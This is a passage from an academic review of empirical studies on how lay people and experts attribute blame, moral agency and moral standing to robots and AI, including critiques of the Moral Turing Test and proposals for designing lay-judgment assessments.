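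Other results count against the claim. In the recklessness experiment, people judged the farming company more harshly when it used the least capable robot. In the 1995 study, most of the students who blamed a person cited negligence or something similar.

We could test the claim with a story in which an AI does harm even though its developer and user took every reasonable precaution. Participants would say separately whether each human did wrong, deserves blame and should pay for the harm. If they said that a human did nothing wrong and deserves no blame but should pay, they would be applying something like strict liability, the legal rule that can make a dog's owner pay for a bite even if the owner wasn't careless. The answers would show that people blame humans they consider innocent only if participants said that a human did nothing wrong but deserves blame.

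Noh has since worked with the philosopher Dongwoo Kim on what people mean by "responsible", and they summarize two experiments in the same conference program. In the first, participants divided a fixed amount of responsibility between an AI, its developer and its user, and the AI got a significant share. In the second, they rated each party on eight notions connected with responsibility. Seven of the eight fell into three groups:

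- *Descriptive*: causing the harm and violating a standard.
- *Functional*: explaining what happened and preventing it from happening again.
- *Retributive*: deserving blame, deserving punishment and owing money.

The AI scored about as high as the humans on the first two and much lower on the third. Kim and Noh conclude that people see AI systems as things to explain, fix and improve, and reserve blame for humans.

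That is hard to reconcile with Noh's first claim if a moral agent is a fitting target of blame. Engineers also explain and fix a collapsed bridge without blaming it. Noh can reply that, on the functionalist conception, the blame goes to the humans, so the AI doesn't have to deserve any. But then it isn't clear what people add by treating the AI as a moral agent, beyond saying that it malfunctioned and that someone is responsible.

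The grouping also casts doubt on the third claim. People who thought that a party owed money tended to think it deserved blame and punishment too, so they may not separate compensation from fault as neatly as strict liability does. The eighth notion, intention, belonged to none of the groups. Kim and Noh infer that people judge responsibility for professional negligence without looking for a guilty mind. That may be true, but negligence doesn't require intention in humans either, so we learn little about machines in particular.

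### A quick reaction that reflection overrides

People might blame robots without having any settled concept of robot moral agency. According to the philosophers Adam Arico, Brian Fiala and Shaun Nichols, simple features can lead us to classify something as an agent, and we then feel an automatic pull to think of it as conscious, though we often resist that pull on reflection. McLaughlin and Rose say we have a similar gut reaction to robots with eyes, faces and human-sounding voices, but not to an iPad.

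Björnsson and Shepherd describe the main experiment, in which participants saw pictures of insects, plants, vehicles and moving natural objects, and said as fast as they could whether each could feel pain, happiness or anger. Participants said yes most often to insects. They were also slower to say no to insects than to vehicles, as if they had to overcome a first impulse to say yes. But they were also slow to say no to plants, which are not obvious examples of agents, so perhaps people hesitate over anything alive.

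Arico and colleagues were explaining judgments about consciousness, but we can extend the idea to blame. People who blame a robot would be following their first reaction, and those who object that it is only a machine would have overridden that reaction. This would explain why one student started to call Robovie "someone" and switched to "something". It explains the recklessness experiment less well, because participants had to work out what the robot could know from only a written description, which takes some thought.

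The theory predicts that people will blame robots more when they have to answer quickly. A study would count against the theory if people with five seconds to answer blamed a robot no more than people who first had to write down what it could and couldn't do.

### Robots as depictions of characters

Clark and Fischer propose that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character. A child who chats with a hand puppet responds to the puppet's personality while knowing there is a hand inside. On this view, adults do something similar when they argue with Robovie. This explains why people can talk about a robot's decisions and then deny that it has a mind. It also fits Noh's second claim, since we hold a ventriloquist responsible for the dummy's insults.

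A paper in *Social Robots with AI*, the conference volume that includes Noh's chapter, gives a related explanation for why people attribute emotions to robots they know have no feelings. Familiar situations activate learned scripts, which include expectations about how everyone involved should feel. Neither explanation requires people to believe that the robot is an agent.

Two replies to Clark and Fischer bear on blame. Eng, Yam and Gray (2023) argue in *People treat social robots as real social agents* that people treat a moving, talking machine as a real agent with a mind, not as a representation of one. Franklin, Awad and colleagues (2023), in *Unpredictable robots elicit responsibility attributions*, object that the theory can't account for people who hold a robot responsible for something neither its user nor its programmer could have predicted. The bank-hacking results support this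 objection, because people blamed the AI much more when the hacking was its own idea, and a representation such as a ventriloquist's dummy has no ideas of its own.

Still, participants in vignette studies are reading fiction, and they can blame a robot in a story as readily as any other fictional character. The Robovie study is a better test because the robot actually cost participants money, and most of them still held it accountable after the game. Clark and Fischer could answer that the interviewer's questions led participants to resume the pretense.

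A result would be harder to explain away if people had to decide who should really repay the lost $20, and they asked less of the designers because they blamed the robot. People who were only pretending that the robot was at fault would have no reason to ask less of its designers.

### Several concepts

The simplest alternative to Noh's account is that people have different concepts. On this account, some require a mind that can feel, some require only choice, and others will call anything responsible if it caused the harm and needs fixing. Averaging their answers could make it seem that people blame machines moderately and don't much care about consciousness, even if few individuals think that way.

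Kim and Noh's three kinds of responsibility suggest a variation on this, in which each person has several senses of "responsible" and uses whichever seems to fit the question. If everyone has the same senses, people share more than their answers suggest, and much of their disagreement comes from the word's ambiguity. We can't tell from a factor analysis whether this is true, because participants who disagree about blame can produce the same three factors as participants who agree.

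To find out, researchers could ask separately whether the robot caused the harm, needs correction and deserves blame, and compare only participants who agree about what the robot knew, chose and felt. If those participants mostly agreed about blame too, that would be strong evidence against the idea that they have different concepts. If they still disagreed, as Ana and Carla do about the delivery robot, a clearer question wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

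## Moral Turing tests and other assessments that rely on lay judgment

The Moral Turing Test, which Allen, Varner and Zinser published in 2000, is the best-known test of moral agency that relies on ordinary people's judgments. They wanted to assess machines without first settling which moral theory is correct.

### The test and its comparative version

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser restricted the conversation to morality. The machine passes their version, and counts as a moral agent by this criterion, if judges identify it no more often than they would by guessing. Someone who cares only about consequences and someone who thinks lying is always wrong can both serve as judges, because neither has to say which answers are right.

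Allen and his coauthors had doubts about this version because it rewards talking about morality, while a moral agent should also act well. They therefore considered giving judges pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. But a machine could fail that test if judges recognized it by its consistently better behavior. In their final version, the comparative Moral Turing Test, judges say whether one of the two is less moral than the other. The machine passes if it isn't judged less moral than the human.

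The change brings back the problem that the original test avoided. Researchers can check whether judges correctly identified the passage a machine wrote, but they have only the judges' own standards for deciding which agent is less moral.

Suppose a machine always sacrifices one person to save several, the human in the comparison never does, and half the public approves of each policy. No judge thinks the two are equally moral, but the machine would pass if the panel split evenly. If 20 randomly chosen judges decide by majority, the machine will fail about 41% of the time. With 1,000 judges, it will fail about 49% of the time, which is even closer to a coin toss.

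Even if all the judges agree, they might be rating how well the robot behaves rather than whether it is a moral agent, as people seem to do on the Perceived Moral Agency scale. For example, Carla won't blame anything that cannot feel, but she could still sincerely say that the delivery robot behaves better than most couriers.

### Checking the design instead

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that the test is not enough for an ethical evaluation of an autonomous system. They propose verification instead. Engineers would design the system to be transparent and to make decisions from explicitly represented norms, so that others could check them.

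An inspector examining a hospital robot that hands out medicine could find its rule against giving a drug without a nurse's approval, then check whether any situation would lead the robot to break it. Even many impressive conversations with the robot about patient safety wouldn't establish whether such a situation exists.

Verification doesn't require the public to share a concept of moral agency, though somebody still has to choose the norms. It checks only whether a machine follows those norms, which a machine can do without being a moral agent. The method suits systems whose engineers write the norms down, whereas a language model learns its moral vocabulary from training data and has no list of rules for an inspector to read.

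Philosophers still disagree about the value of the Moral Turing Test. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test*, and he published a further defense in 2025 after Diane Proudfoot compared it with Turing's own test.

### GPT-4 against the best of 68 undergraduates

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) say in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* that nobody had systematically tried either version before. They recruited a sample of American adults representative by age, gender and ethnicity, and analyzed answers from 286 of them.

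The participants read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five acts were moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five merely broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote one passage in each pair. The researchers used GPT-4's first attempt, but for the other passages they chose the best answers from 68 philosophy students.

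In the first round, participants weren't told that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed. For each pair, participants said which author was more virtuous, more intelligent and so on, or that they had no preference. The table shows how many more times, out of ten, the average participant picked GPT-4 than the human.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
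| More rational | 2.40 |
| Agreed with more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| A better person | 1.08 |
| More compassionate | None |

GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. Its lead was largest for intelligence and much smaller for the qualities closest to morality. In ten comparisons on virtue, the average participant preferred GPT-4 only about one more time than the students. The standard deviation was 2.36, twice the lead, so a fair number of participants probably preferred the students.

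The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants were right about 71% of the time on average, and 80.1% of them were right on more than half of the pairs. So GPT-4 failed the original test, though it had just passed the comparative test with the same passages and judges.

Style explains more simply than quality how participants could tell GPT-4's passages from the students'. About 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length, and GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters against the students' 324. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's passages because they were better than the humans', but their results count somewhat against this. Participants were slightly better at identifying GPT-4's passages about conventions, even though its lead in quality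 was larger for the moral transgressions.

The participants didn't seem to regard AI in general as a moral authority. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their willingness to ask an AI for moral advice at 2.38 and the likelihood that a computer could ever become conscious at 2.28. But they gave a higher rating, 3.52, when asked how far AI systems should be held responsible for the information they share.

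Aharoni and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-4 has moral intelligence. They point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral transgressions from breaches of convention. Almost any literate adult can explain why armed robbery is wrong, and we learn little from the explanation about how that adult would behave.

### When judges suspect a machine

In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) asked 230 people to read moral assessments by humans and language models, guess which were AI-generated, and say how much they agreed with each. People preferred the models' assessments overall, but they agreed less with any assessment they believed was AI-generated.

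Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. The causation could also run in the opposite direction, if people who dislike an answer are quicker to suspect that a machine wrote it. If it is a bias, whether it matters depends on the purpose of the test. The quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, so hiding the author makes a comparison of moral advice fairer. But people who think that moral agency requires consciousness mainly need to know what kind of thing the author is, and a blind test withholds that information.

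Newer studies compare language models with people more expert than undergraduates. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites one in which a model rivaled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. It also cites MoReBench, a benchmark that evaluates a model's moral reasoning as well as its conclusions. Evaluating the reasoning is a step toward what Arnold and Scheutz wanted, although a model's written reasoning isn't the same as norms that engineers can inspect in its design.

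Other researchers compare models' ratings directly with people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which the ratings of GPT-3.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings across 464 moral scenarios. Even a correlation this high may not justify replacing the panel of judges with a model, because when people are split on a scenario, the model's rating may be close to their average but far from nearly all of their individual ratings.

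### Standing that depends on relationships, behavior or properties

Philosophers have also proposed ways to decide whether a robot is a moral patient, and some give ordinary people's responses a central role. In a care home, one resident might say goodnight to a companion robot every evening, while the cleaner keeps it in a cupboard with the mops.

The philosopher David Gunkel holds that moral status comes from how we respond to another being when we actually encounter it, before we know anything about its inner workings. On this view, the resident can owe the robot something even if the resident and the cleaner don't share a concept. But to decide whether to scrap the robot, the care home needs a shared concept, or at least a rule about whose relationship with the robot counts.

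Coeckelbergh's less direct proposal, as Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) explain it in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, is that a robot could matter morally because humans, who matter in themselves, value it. They can value it for different reasons, just as townspeople can agree to preserve a church without agreeing about God. The proposal requires some way to weigh one person's attachment against another's indifference, but it doesn't require people to share a concept of moral status.

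The philosopher John Danaher argues that if a robot behaves similarly enough to beings whose high moral status we already accept, we should grant it significant status too. Observers could make this comparison without polling anybody, but they would still have to agree on which behaviors count and how similar they must be. The participant who said that Robovie was only "programmed to act upset" would reject the comparison from the start.

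Public opinion matters least in Schwitzgebel and Garza's (2015) *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They argue that an artificial being with no morally relevant difference from a human would deserve similar consideration, and that having created it would probably add to our obligations. If they are right, such a being would matter morally even if everyone agreed that it didn't.

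Bryson, in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, thinks that neither discovery nor simple reasoning can settle the moral status of AI, because societies construct their ethical systems as well as their machines. She wants societies to decide the question, and her own decision is that we shouldn't build AI to which we would have obligations. A society can use surveys to learn what its members currently think about robots, but it would still have to make that decision.

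Some proposals turn human judgment into an explicit test. In *The Turing triage test*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines that we can save only one of two people, then replaces one of them with an AI. If the choice is still a dilemma, the AI has moral standing comparable to a human's. The test has no result if people disagree, with one person hesitating between the robot and a stranger and another not.

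*Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test* avoids this by asking a factual question. Participants tried to tell whether a robot dog was acting autonomously or under human control. Their answers can again be marked right or wrong, but an autonomous robot dog that they couldn't distinguish from a human-controlled one would have shown only lifelike behavior, which the researchers treat as a first step toward moral value.

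### Whether an AI's art changes how people see the AI

If moral standing arises from interaction, people might see a machine differently after interacting with it. Lima and colleagues tested this with AI-generated paintings. In one experiment, with 140 people, they measured how much agency and experience people attributed to the AI that made the paintings. In another, with 263 people, they varied how highly the paintings were valued, to see whether an AI gains moral standing by producing valuable things.

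Neither experiment showed any significant effect on the AI's moral standing. Overvaluing the images may even have lowered the agency people saw in the AI. People whom the researchers first prompted to think about the AI's mind also judged its art less favorably, an effect in the opposite direction from the one Gunkel's view suggests. Participants seem to have brought their beliefs about what the machine is into the encounter.

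This is a weak test of the relational proposals. Looking at some pictures creates much less of a relationship than saying goodnight to a robot for two years, and samples of this size could miss a small effect. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also argue about how we *should* ground moral status, so they could accept the result and say that people are doing it badly. But the result doesn't support the expectation that public concern for machines will follow automatically from using them.

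### Children, adults and the teddy bear

Anyone who relies on lay judgment to assess robots must also decide which lay people to ask. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, compared 415 children, across three experiments, with 156 American adults. In the first two experiments, participants heard about Drew, who was a human boy, a robot or a toy bear. In one story a boy pushes Drew to the ground, and in another a boy calls Drew a mean name. Participants said whether Drew was hurt and, if so, how much, which gave a score from 0 to 3. They also rated Drew's ability to feel things such as fear and happiness.

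| Average score (0–3) | Human boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much Drew was hurt, children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| How much Drew was hurt, adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| What Drew can feel, children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| What Drew can feel, adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

In the first experiment, the 116 children, aged 4 to 13, thought the robot was hurt nearly as much as the boy, while the adults mostly thought it wasn't hurt at all. Across the studies with children, older children were more likely to deny that robots have feelings and gave robots less moral standing.

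The ratings for the bear are a reason for caution. The children rated it 2.04 for being hurt, and even the adults rated it slightly higher than the robot. Few adults can believe that name-calling hurts a stuffed toy, so some participants were probably playing along with the story or thinking of damage. In a supplementary analysis that counted only whether the children answered yes or no, their answers about being hurt didn't differ between the boy, the robot and the bear.

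The adults also disagreed more than their average suggests. Their answers had a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.23, which on this scale is possible only if roughly 70% of the answers were "no", about a fifth were that the robot was hurt "a lot", and hardly any were in between. Reinecke and colleagues nevertheless write that adults "overwhelmingly" denied moral standing and mental life to robots.

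The adults' answers are consistent in some ways. Those who credited Drew with more feeling thought Drew was hurt more, while crediting Drew with more capacity for planning and self-control made no clear difference. The adults also wanted only slightly less punishment for wronging the robot than the boy. This needn't conflict with their view that the robot wasn't hurt, because a person can disapprove of the bully's cruelty whatever its target.

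The children are probably naive about feelings, and we don't usually let six-year-olds decide what can suffer. But some attitudes that develop with age look more like prejudice than knowledge. Reinecke and colleagues cite research in which children were less inclined than adults to save humans at the expense of animals, and the adults' view isn't obviously better.

The proposals differ on what to do when children and adults disagree. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that neither group's opinion settles the matter. On a relational view, a child's attachment to a robot is a relationship like any other, and there is no clear reason to count it for less than an adult's. A regulator who polled only adults would therefore be taking a side without saying so. The children in these studies will also soon be adults, and nobody knows whether they will then judge robots as today's adults do.

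### Whether experts would make better judges

Experts could at least say what they mean by moral agency. *Perspectives about artificial moral agents* (Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 50 scholars who had published on AI ethics. Each sorted 45 statements into a grid from −5 (disagree most) to 5 (agree most), with only a few places at either end. The researchers then used a form of factor analysis that groups people by how similarly they sorted the statements.

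They found five camps, to which 42 of the scholars clearly belonged. The supplement, *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*, gives the typical position of each camp on every statement:

| Statement | Machine ethics (13 scholars) | Ethical verification (9) | Morally uncertain machines (8) | Human exceptionalism (9) | Machine objectivism (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs lack free will, so they can never be independent moral agents | −5 | −3 | −5 | 4 | −5 |
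| Computers lack the understanding that moral agency requires | −2 | −2 | −3 | 5 | −5 |
| Use a Moral Turing Test to evaluate machines | −2 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Evaluate machines by verifying transparency, accountability and predictability | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The experts disagreed on free will about as sharply as the scale allows. One scholar called it "a basic condition of responsibility", and another thought that even humans probably lack it in any radical sense. The verification and exceptionalist camps both strongly rejected the idea that humans and machines are essentially alike as moral agents, but for different reasons. The verification camp pointed to consciousness and didn't accept the exceptionalists' argument from free will. A panel made up of both camps would therefore seem to agree more than it did.

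A regulator who appointed experts would therefore have to choose among the camps, and the choice could decide the verdict. The study doesn't show how common each camp is, because only 18% of the invited scholars took part and three people define the smallest camp. The statistical method is also designed to make the groups as distinct as possible, so the real divisions may be blurrier.

The camps were closer on how to test machines. All five ranked verification above the Moral Turing Test, although the exceptionalists barely distinguished the two. The scores rank statements against one another, so a −1 doesn't necessarily mean outright rejection. One scholar objected to the test because humans often behave badly, so a machine that passes for human may too, and human conduct is therefore the wrong thing "to test against".

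### Asking which practices should include machines

Behdadi and Munthe (2020) propose that we stop debating what moral agency requires and ask instead how, and how far, machines should take part in practices where humans normally have moral agency and responsibility. For the hospital robot, we would ask whether it may choose a dose, who must be able to overrule it, and who answers to the patient if it is wrong.

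People who disagree about the concept can often agree on such questions. Ana, Ben and Carla could all accept that the delivery robot's company should pay the medical bill and that the robot should stay off crowded sidewalks. They would need to agree about risks and about fairness to the victim, and legislatures and courts already know how to handle disputes about both.

The proposal doesn't entirely remove the question of whether robots are moral agents. Punishment and apology, for example, make sense only if the one being punished or apologizing can be to blame. If someone suggests that the hospital's robot should apologize to a patient, we need some view of what the robot is to say whether it would be apologizing or just playing a recording. For dosing and deliveries, though, the proposal seems right, and regulators can use it without waiting for philosophers to agree.

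Lay judgments are still the right evidence when the question is about people. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, distinguish the status people attribute to an AI from its actual status, and argue that psychologists should study the attributed status and leave the actual one open. Attributed status has consequences of its own. They cite experiments in which people who saw more agency in an AI felt less in control, even though their actual control hadn't changed. A hospital that wants to know whether nurses will stop double-checking a robot should ask nurses, whatever the robot's actual status.

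### Designing an assessment that uses lay judges

An assessor who does need lay judges can make their disagreements visible. Each way of doing so has a price.

The most useful change is to ask judges about separate capacities as well as blame. They could say whether the robot could foresee the harm, could have done otherwise and can feel, and then say which of these they think blame requires, so that Ben's view can be distinguished from Carla's.

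This makes the questionnaire longer, and people who have never wondered whether a robot could have done otherwise will tick a box anyway. The extra questions can also change the answers, just as thinking about an AI's mind changed people's opinion of its art. Assessors can check for this by asking half the judges about blame first, but then only half the sample answers in each order. If they also want to compare the robot with a human, they need to show that the questions work the same way for both.

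Judges should also have the option to answer that blame does not apply to this kind of thing, separate from "no blame" and "don't know". Otherwise, the same answer can cover different views, as with the "no preference" option in Aharoni and colleagues' study. A participant who found both authors equally virtuous would have chosen it, and so would one who thought that nobody can judge virtue from a few sentences.

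However, the option lets tired participants avoid thinking about the question, and it may lead others to think the question is silly. Giving it to a random half of the judges would show how much it changes the results. Scores from such a questionnaire also won't be directly comparable with those from older studies in which everyone had to choose a number.

Assessors could let people answer in their own words instead. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) showed each of 442 Americans a video of one of three robots and asked them to describe how humans might treat it well or badly. Banks chose this method because researchers usually decide in advance what should matter to people about robots. The answers were richer than ratings, but somebody has to read and classify them all, and the prompt already presupposed that people can treat a robot well or badly.

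Reporting the whole distribution of answers takes almost no effort. If Reinecke and colleagues had reported how many adults gave each answer, nobody would need to work out from a standard deviation that about a fifth of the answers were "a lot". Using the distribution is harder when a regulator wants one number and gets a chart with two peaks. Someone then has to decide how much agreement is enough, such as 80% of judges, and should do so before seeing the results, because otherwise they will tend to choose a threshold that suits them.

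Finally, assessors should publish the results both with and without the people they exclude, since leaving out those who reject the question can greatly raise the average blame. Companies and critics could then quote whichever set they prefer, so assessors should announce in advance which is the main one. No analysis can recover the views of people who gave up. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, 64 of the 363 people who agreed to take part never submitted complete answers. Most probably got bored or were interrupted, but if someone quits because a question about a robot's guilt seems absurd, the data won't include that objection.
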